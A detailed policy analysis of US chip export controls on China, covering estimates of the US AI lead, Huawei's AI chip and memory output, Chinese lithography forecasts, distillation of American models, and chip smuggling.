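In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates that America led by six to 12 months. K3 topped one ranking, in which people preferred its web pages to those of every American model tested, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems on a mathematics benchmark where some American models came close to 90. In British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the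 top American models averaged 76.2, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3*, acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis, distinguishes how long ago American models were as good as K3 from how long China will need to match the best current American model. It estimates that K3 scores about 155.5 on Epoch's index, a level American models had passed 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But it expects Chinese models to need 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April to a limited group of users. The second figure is larger because progress at the American frontier had sped up.

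The lag formula is forward-looking, so its estimate of nine to 12 months is comparable to the forecast of 8.6 to 11 months. The two ranges agree well, but this may be partly chance, because the forecast extends trend lines from a few models and Mythos Preview's score is converted from Anthropic's own scale.

Later evidence points the same way. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

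Percentage gaps are much less informative than gaps in time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) takes its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent. When a test has a maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach it, regardless of how far apart they are in time. Benchmarks also compare single models and do not measure how many copies each country can run, which a chip shortage reduces most directly.

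The lead in late 2026 was probably between five and 11 months. Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months. The formula can be rearranged to give the compute gap needed for a lead of t years, G = gᵗ. If g is between 7.5 and 15, a one-year lead requires a 7.5- to 15-fold gap, which is within reach. A two-year lead requires a 56- to 225-fold gap. Chip controls alone are unlikely to produce that, so the upper end of Anthropic's range depends heavily on keeping algorithms secret and preventing copying.

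### Small training runs and large research budgets

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

That is a modest amount of computing. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its advertised speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so about 29,000 of them could finish in a hundred days. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A country with a tenth of the world's compute can find 29,000 H100-equivalents. If denial was meant to stop China from training any frontier model, it has already failed.

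backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. That is a fair point, but it rescues a threshold only for a while, since better algorithms keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires.

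The case for denial is stronger when it targets total research compute. The 10^26 operations cover only the training of a model that the developer already knows how to build. Working out how to build it takes many smaller runs, most of which fail and none of which count towards that total. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithms matter more than the size of the final run, and researchers need chips to find them, then a country short of chips falls behind in developing better algorithms.

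Chinese laboratories can skip much of that search if they learn the results from others, which is why secrecy and copying keep coming up in the argument over hardware.

### The gap without controls

The United States would have had more AI compute than China even without the controls. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures overstate the lead the United States would have had anyway, because they omit Chinese state money and because some investors may have stayed away when Chinese firms could not get chips. Still, the controls are unlikely to account for the whole sevenfold gap in compute.

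If China would have had twice as much compute without the controls, the compute gap would be 3.5-fold instead of sevenfold, and the lag would be about a third shorter, whatever the value of g. If China would have had three times as much, the lag would be a little under half as long, or roughly four or five months instead of nine to 12. On assumptions like these, the controls had lengthened the US lead by about three to seven months by late 2026. They may add more later, since the H800 and other chips sold under the early rules let Chinese developers put off the worst of the shortage.

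In May 2023 the best American models led the best Chinese models by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on the benchmarks in Stanford's index, and that lead nearly vanished while the controls were in force. Critics can cite this as evidence against the controls, but the scores are also consistent with the defenders' argument that Chinese laboratories started late and would have caught up faster with more chips.

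The laboratories' own statements favour the defenders of the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its technical report on the V3.2 model in late 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to the use of less computing power in training. The interview is somewhat weaker evidence, because a company that wants chips has a reason to complain about not having them. The technical report is harder to dismiss, because in it DeepSeek explains a weakness in its own product to other engineers.

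### Efficiency learned under scarcity

Others argue that the shortage led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. The standard example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's export-grade H800 chips. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. In January 2025 it scored higher on the index than o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

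Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect across the whole field in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. The researchers also counted how often developers copied public code for language models to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. These are correlations in time, and Chinese developers might have turned to cheap open models anyway to win users from richer competitors.

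Even if a shortage of chips did lead developers to find more efficient methods, the gains would have to be large to make up for the missing chips. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a Moonshot technique that matched an ordinary model's performance with 20 per cent less training compute. At g = 6, that saving is equivalent to about six weeks of progress. To offset a halving of its compute, a country would need to double its efficiency through inventions it would not have made with plenty of chips.

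For scarcity to give Chinese laboratories an advantage, they would also have to keep their more efficient methods to themselves. They publish much of what they find, and an American company with seven times the compute can use the same methods. American developers also have a motive to save compute, because they run out of chips too. Kaplan's figure shows that a company with far more compute than any Chinese laboratory trains frontier models on surprisingly little of it. Scarcity has probably made Chinese developers better engineers, but it is hard to see how it has helped them more than extra chips would have.

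### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is a more direct way around denial. A developer needs an account with the American company and enough chips to train on the answers, but it skips many of the experiments that went into the original. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work instead of paying human experts.

In the lag formula, distillation has the opposite effect to secrecy and shortens the lag. If copying cuts the compute needed to a third, a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3, and at g = 6 the lag falls from 1.3 years to about eight months. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the true factor. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation campaigns to Chinese companies, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Chinese scores on one popular index have risen faster than American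 ones since about August to October 2025, despite the disadvantage in chips. The analysis lists distillation as one possible explanation. Others are that following a known path is easier than finding it, that developers may train towards well-known tests, and that the two Chinese companies with the steepest curves may simply have been lucky.

A student model can pick up a skill from its teacher's answers but has trouble going beyond them, so distillation can keep a developer close behind the leader but is a poor way to overtake it. It also works only on models that outsiders can use. When Anthropic confined Mythos Preview to selected partners, it cut off most would-be copiers, which widened the forward-looking gap. However, an American company that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling it, and a coalition that wants to share AI with dozens of members will find it difficult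 to keep the model's answers away from everyone else.

### What a few months are worth

A nine-month lead would be trivial in most industries, but it may matter in AI because AI is speeding up AI research, so whoever is ahead may also be moving faster.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

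Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a nine-month lead corresponds to about 10 points. If AI progressed four times as fast, the same lead would correspond to 42 points, close to the roughly 48 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A rival nine months behind would then be in something like the position of the medieval swordsmen in Amodei's comparison.

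Denial would also slow a rival more if AI systems did most of the research. In Greenblatt's model, a tenfold shortage of compute slows a rival's research 2.8-fold if it has as many researchers as the leader. Once most of the researchers are AI systems, the same shortage also reduces their number, and research slows tenfold. Tadepalli argues that more than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from growth in research compute, whereas METR had attributed 80 per cent of it to AI itself. Under either explanation, a shortage of chips would slow a country's progress.

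There is good reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. The acceleration in AI progress may fade as the easy improvements run out, in which case a rival nine months behind would reach about the same level of capability. Spies could steal a finished model and eliminate the lead within hours. Even a vastly better model would take time to turn into weapons, factories or medicines, and a government may spend six months of a nine-month lead deciding what to do.

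Amodei has most recently stressed using the lead for safety, and nine months looks short for that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risks very low will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of AI improving AI, by a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. A year is also longer than the lead, so if the coalition slowed down by that much on its own and China kept its pace, China would reach an intelligence explosion about three months before the coalition.

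## How fast China can make its own chips and equipment

Denial gives the coalition a lead only while China cannot make enough AI chips for itself. Epoch AI's 2026 study *Huawei's roadmap to 2031* gives the most detailed public estimate of output at Huawei, China's leading producer. Five things limit that output: lithography, the share of chips that work, memory, packaging and software.

### What holds Huawei back

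SMIC makes Huawei's processors on DUV machines from ASML, exposing each layer several times to get finer lines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should raise that density by only about 20 per cent, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

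Chipmakers call the share of working chips the yield. One speck of dust or misprint can ruin a chip, and a large chip is more likely to have one:

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

Here A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per square millimetre. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 per cent of the copies of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips from the same production line would work.

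The formula probably explains Huawei's surprising switch to smaller pieces of silicon. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 contains two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect rate, this change would raise the yield per piece from 18 to 35 per cent, so each wafer would give about twice as much working silicon. The drawback is that the 950 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, while the 910C has about four fifths.

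SMIC can also make up for a low yield by using more wafers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A small share of these would be enough for more than a million Ascend processors. They concluded that the main shortage was in HBM.

Chinese firms had prepared for that shortage by importing about 13 million stacks of HBM. Samsung sent 7 million of them in the month between when the United States announced its controls in December 2024 and when they took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

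The replacement high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to come mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT has begun to make small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) put its yield at only 20 to 30 per cent. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the source.

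Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a base of fine wiring. It matters more to Huawei than to most chip designers, because Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as powerful as the 950. Denser transistors can make it only about 1.2 times as powerful, so the remaining factor of 3.3 must come from putting more silicon into each package. China has decades of experience in packaging and can still import most of the machines for it. But a larger package has more connections that can fail, and each failure wastes more processors and memory.

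Huawei also plans to stack processor layers, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and expects to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Both layers of a stack have to work, so if 70 per cent of small phone chips are good, about half of the two-layer stacks will be. At a yield of 12 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of stacks would work. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made on a much finer process.

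Huawei's software for programming its chips, called CANN, is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia's chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Ascend 910C has 80 per cent of the processing power of Nvidia's H100 on paper, but that DeepSeek's researchers measured about 60 per cent in practice.

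This is probably the weakness that Chinese firms can fix fastest, because fixing it takes no foreign machines. Chinese laboratories that cannot get Nvidia chips run more of their work on Ascend and report its faults to Huawei. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But data crossing Huawei's system has to pass through several layers of switches, so a program runs well only if most of its traffic stays between neighbouring chips.

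### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI starts from memory because that is the scarcest part. For each source of memory open to Huawei, it estimates how many chips Huawei could equip, and then converts those chips into H100-equivalents. For 2026 the result is roughly this:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
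| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined processing power of 23 million H100s. It expects Huawei to make a quarter as many chips, each with on average less than a sixth of the processing power, so Huawei's total processing power would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, that share would be only 6 per cent.

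A third of Huawei's chips in the table depend on foreign HBM, and Huawei may not be able to get more. Epoch AI therefore also estimates what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes that:

- CXMT raises its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.
- Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.
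- XMC, a smaller Chinese maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.
- A finished chip appears five months after work starts on its memory.
- Nvidia uses 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 per cent in the two years after.

On these assumptions, Huawei's output is about half a per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028, when Huawei makes roughly 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

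This estimate leaves out the 950PR, Huawei's most common chip, because it does not use HBM. If its memory does come from CXMT, Huawei could already make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output, without any foreign memory. The 950PR is less useful, since its memory is only half as fast as the 910C's. Huawei recommends it for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data to and from memory.

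Huawei's main problem changes between 2026 and 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power into two factors:

gap = (ratio of usable HBM) × (ratio of processing power per gigabyte of HBM)

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

In 2026 Nvidia is far ahead of Huawei mostly because it has much more memory. CXMT's growth shrinks that advantage by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips provide nine times as much processing power per gigabyte as Huawei's. More memory alone would therefore help Huawei less and less. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply in 2028, an implausible amount worth over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

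The gap is narrower in memory speed than in processing power. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output measured by memory speed is 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Memory speed matters most when a chip serves a finished model, so denial probably hurts China somewhat less in serving models than in training them.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China's total memory production reaches 2 million wafers a month, and 30 per cent of it is HBM. That would be 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, enough for Huawei to make between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia will probably make more than that in 2026, so Huawei would still be more than four years behind in volume.

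The compute gap between the two countries is only about sevenfold, since China's stock includes many chips it bought or smuggled. If China had to rely on its own production and the gap grew to 25-fold, the lag formula would give a lead of 14 to 19 months, up from nine to 12 at the present gap. A 100-fold gap would give 20 to 27 months. Anthropic's hope for a lead of up to two years is therefore more plausible than it seems from the present gap, but only if the coalition cuts off nearly all of China's other sources of chips.

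### Two earlier estimates

McGuire reached similar percentages with a simpler method, multiplying an assumed number of Huawei chips by the performance in Huawei's published plans. In his high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which equals 5, 4 and 2 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in those years. With half as many chips, the share falls to about 1 per cent by 2027. The share falls despite the rising number of chips because Nvidia's best chip goes from five to 17 times as powerful as Huawei's.

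McGuire argued against selling H200s to China, and he chose numbers generous to Huawei so that nobody could accuse him of understating the competition. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 lies between his two cases. Both analyses took their performance figures from the two companies' published plans, so their agreement on performance is weaker evidence than it seems.

Patel and colleagues predicted that the memory shortage would cut Huawei's production from 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026. They were about right on the supply of Chinese HBM, which by Epoch AI's figure is enough for 240,000 chips. But Huawei was on course to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of these use the slower kind of memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models, and the stockpile of foreign HBM also lasted longer than they expected.

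Analysts who forecast the effect of a shortage tend to assume that the buyer will keep making the same product. Huawei instead redesigned its product around the memory it could get. The control on HBM still worked, but it lowered the quality of Huawei's chips rather than the number. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 could be wrong for the same reason, and it also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers.

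### The forecast for DUV machines

China cannot expand its most advanced chip production without more immersion DUV machines, and nearly all of these come from ASML. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* with a partner publication, The Substrate. It estimates when China could replace ASML's machines with its own. The forecast uses ASML's history as a base rate. It measures how long ASML or the whole industry took to get from one stage to another, then adds that time to the year China reached the earlier stage.

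| Goal | Starting point in China | Years it took elsewhere | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV | Founding of the lithography firm SMEE, 2002 | 30 | 2032 |
| DUV | SMEE's first simple DUV machine, 2011 | 27 | 2038 |
| DUV | Immersion prototype, 2025 | 8 to 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 23 | 2038 |
| EUV | Start of serious work, 2021 | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV | EUV prototype, 2025 | 12 to 14 | 2037–2039 |

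The AI Futures Project concluded that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. It argued that anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs a strong reason.

About a month later, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was already making immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters identified it the next day as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, presented the news as an embarrassment for a forecast "barely a month old".

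The five Chinese machines, which still need testing, are a long way from the AI Futures Project's DUV goal, which it defined as large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. ASML sells about 130 immersion machines a year. The AI Futures Project had already included the Yuliangsheng prototype that SMIC was testing in its calculation, and knew that the company hoped for mass production in 2027. A chipmaker cares mainly about how many wafers a machine can process, how accurately it lines up each exposure with the last, and how often it breaks down. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan made much the same point, according to Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*.

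Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* relays a comparison of the Chinese design with ASML's NXT:1950i. ASML shipped that model in 2009, by the AI Futures Project's dating, and a successor capable of 7-nanometre chips in 2015. TSMC began selling 7-nanometre chips in 2018. If China reached the 2009 stage in 2026, the forecasters' method of applying the same intervals gives 2032–2035, one year earlier than the previous estimate.

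The forecasters discuss China's advantages over ASML but leave them out of their dates, a weakness that matters more than the July news. ASML's progress from 2009 to 2018 was slow partly because the whole industry had to learn to make 7-nanometre chips, and a machine was of little use until chipmakers were ready for it. SMIC already makes such chips on ASML's machines, so it knows what a Chinese machine has to do and can compare the two side by side. China can also hire ASML's former engineers, take apart machines it has bought, and use AI for software and simulation, none of which ASML could do in the same way.

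China's suppliers are weak. Many of the critical components in the new machines come from Japan, and delays there have limited production in 2026 to about five machines. James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese firms hold less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need. SMEE claims that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its newest machines for chip factories are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even if that is true, the machines cannot work without the remaining components, and SMEE's most advanced product in regular production is an older, dry type of DUV machine.

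The bank UBS is more optimistic about China than the AI Futures Project. In September 2026 it estimated that China could produce immersion DUV machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The estimates differ partly because of how they define the milestone, since a company can produce many machines before its customers use them to make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale. Large-scale 7-nanometre production on Chinese machines seems most likely in the early 2030s, a few years earlier than ASML's history suggests. Delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027, or published yields from a Chinese factory that uses them, would be a good reason to expect it sooner.

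### EUV light without chips

Forecasters agree more about EUV. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. Its analyst compared China's position to ASML's in 2004, about 15 years before ASML's EUV machines went into mass production. The same interval would put China's machines in mass production around 2041, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), the lithography researcher Ahn Jin-ho considers a one-off demonstration possible but high-volume manufacturing within ten years unlikely.

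Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese government project had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year, partly with components from old ASML machines. The prototype fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by then. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

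In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the company claims 90 per cent Chinese content and that the source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use about 600 watts. The light-sensitive coating needs a certain dose of light, so a machine with a fortieth of the power needs about 40 times as long for each exposure. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts by another method.

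Besides the light source, China needs mirrors, a new kind of mask to carry the circuit pattern, and a vacuum, because air absorbs EUV light. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, mask and exposure environment each took about ten years of research to get close to mass production. China can work on all four at once and knows which approaches failed, so it will probably move faster than ASML did. But to reach commercial production by the early 2030s, it would have to take half as long as ASML took after its demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008.

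### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Critics warn that the controls speed up China's drive to supply itself, and their best evidence is in chipmaking equipment. Chinese chip factories bought about 10 per cent of their equipment from Chinese firms around 2022 and 35 per cent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 per cent. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American firms before the 2022 controls and is now moving towards factories that use mostly Chinese machines. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, has become the fifth largest in the world.

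A factory loses money whenever a machine spoils wafers, so its managers buy the most reliable machine they can get. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE had a prototype of a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 but has hardly sold any, because Chinese chipmakers could buy better ones from abroad. A toolmaker needs customers to use its machines so that it can find their faults. Once foreign suppliers could no longer sell freely, Chinese chipmakers had a reason to put up with Chinese machines and help fix their faults.

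China's history in lithography supports Anthropic's reply that Beijing wanted independence long before the controls. The government founded SMEE in 2002 to build DUV machines, started another lithography programme in 2008 and made EUV a goal in 2015. Patel and colleagues also argue that selling chips to China would not weaken this drive and would only meet China's needs until its own production was ready. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, so Huawei would have a partly protected home market even if the United States sold freely.

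The history before 2022 supports the critics more than the defenders admit. For twenty years China had the ambition and the money but didn't get far in lithography, and while its chipmakers could import freely, Chinese toolmakers had only a tenth of the home market. That share then more than tripled in three years. Some of the growth would have come without the controls, as Chinese firms improved and state funding increased. The third phase of China's main state chip fund alone has about $48 billion, and since the end of 2025 factories that add capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment at home. But such a rule is much easier to impose on chipmakers that already fear losing their foreign suppliers.

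Denial has done less to encourage Chinese substitutes where the technology is hardest. In 2025 Chinese firms supplied over 40 per cent of new etching and deposition machines but only 18 per cent of lithography machines, mostly for older chips and packaging. In March 2026 the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies and a founder of SMIC called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Denial can also slow Chinese toolmakers, because testing a new lithography machine requires advanced etching and inspection machines.

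A protected market does little for China's chips as long as Huawei is short of HBM. That could change around 2028, when Epoch AI expects memory to be less scarce. Huawei would then have the capacity to fill orders that Nvidia loses because of denial, and could use the income to improve its chips.

The coalition also has to weigh faster substitution against the chips China loses in the meantime. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated its output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Patel and colleagues' forecast of Huawei's output turned out to be too low, but even half the gap between these two figures would be larger than everything Huawei made that year. Denial is worthwhile for the coalition if the decisive period for AI is the next few years, but probably not if it comes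 in the late 2030s.

No Chinese firm can yet sell an EUV machine, so blocking ASML's EUV sales carries little risk of helping a competitor that is nearly ready. Restricting immersion DUV machines is riskier. Liu (2026), in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports the view that ASML's dominance is safe from Chinese lithography unless the United States steps in. A complete ban on DUV sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers badly now, but it would also give Aishengna every customer in the country just as its first machines arrive.

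### Parity, self-sufficiency and a fallback

People who say that China will or won't "catch up" can mean quite different things, and the dates differ by a decade or more.

Parity would mean that China makes as much computing power as the coalition, at similar quality. No evidence suggests that this will happen before the mid-2030s. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Huawei will match Nvidia by 2030, and even in its optimistic case the gap is at least fivefold. To catch up after 2030, Huawei will need either EUV machines, which will probably take until the late 2030s or later, or great success in stacking older processors. Huawei hopes that stacking will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Stacked chips would use more power and cost more to make than TSMC's single-layer chips.

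China could become self-sufficient without matching Nvidia's output, because its companies need fewer chips than Nvidia sells worldwide. McGuire notes that China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If that share is a fair guide to Chinese demand, China would want about 5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei can supply less than a fifth of them. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's production in 2030 would be between half and nine tenths of Chinese demand in 2028, estimated the same way. Cambricon and other Chinese designers would add a little. Self-sufficiency is therefore possible in the early 2030s if nearly everything goes well, though demand may keep growing faster than supply.

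China could also get more out of its older technology if its government paid for repeated DUV exposures, including the extra electricity. TrendForce cites a report that China could narrow the compute gap this way, helped by an energy supply that is growing about ten times as fast as America's. Memory, rather than money, is the limit for the next few years, so this spending would have its main effect towards the end of the decade.

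China already makes enough chips for a few vital purposes. Training a typical 2026 Claude model in a hundred days would take about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's output for 2026 is 30 times that. If Huawei's software becomes good enough, no export control could stop the Chinese government from training such a model on Chinese chips. The government could not run nearly as many experiments or serve as many users as an American company, but an army or intelligence service may not need to.

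The least demanding goal is a fallback that takes the fear out of a threat. China does not need chips as good as Nvidia's for this, only chips good enough that it can afford to refuse a deal. How close it is depends on what the coalition threatens to withhold:

- **AI chips.** McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. A threat to stop such sales would be serious until about then, and weaker afterwards.
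- **HBM.** The threat to stop smuggled supplies loses force as CXMT expands, probably between 2027 and 2029. Low yields at CXMT could delay this.
- **DUV machines.** China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024. Twenty Chinese machines a year would not replace that supply, but they would limit the damage from a ban. By UBS's estimate, China could have a real alternative between 2028 and 2031.
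- **Repairs.** Chinese factories depend on ASML machines they already own, which is why a bill in Congress would ban servicing them. New Chinese machines offer some protection, but replacing the whole stock would take well into the 2030s.

Japan could still interrupt the supply of Chinese DUV machines by withholding components, so these dates assume that China replaces the Japanese parts too.

The coalition has never sold EUV machines to China, so it cannot threaten to cut off the supply. It could offer to sell them, and that offer would probably remain valuable until the late 2030s, long after most of its threats had become ineffective.

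## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Huawei can supply less than a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese companies would probably buy in 2026. Foreign chips that the controls should have kept from them fill part of the shortfall. Some are smuggled into China. Others sit in Malaysia or Singapore, and Chinese companies rent them remotely, which American law long allowed. Prosecutors could go after smugglers, but they could do little about rented chips until the United States changed its rules in November 2026.

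### How many chips the smugglers moved

Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. A company outside China buys servers full of Nvidia chips, and some of the servers later turn up inside China. No statistics office records this, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known early estimate in a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Among those that mentioned stock, advertisements for servers listed about 1,200 chips on average and those for single cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. That total could be too high, because several dealers may advertise the same stock, or too low, because the biggest buyers hardly need a public marketplace. Grunewald and Fist used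 other public evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025 and measures processing power instead of the number of chips. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI allowed for undetected cases and gave a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

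The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling leaves a public trace:

total ≈ documented amount / share detected

The documented 300,000 H100-equivalents imply a total of about 660,000 if investigators and reporters have found 45 per cent of smuggled chips, or about 1.6 million if they have found 19 per cent. Researchers cannot measure this share directly because they cannot count undetected cases.

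The CNAS figure covers a single year, and it counts a new chip as one chip even if it has the processing power of three or four H100s. The almost fivefold difference between the two medians therefore does not mean that smuggling grew by that much.

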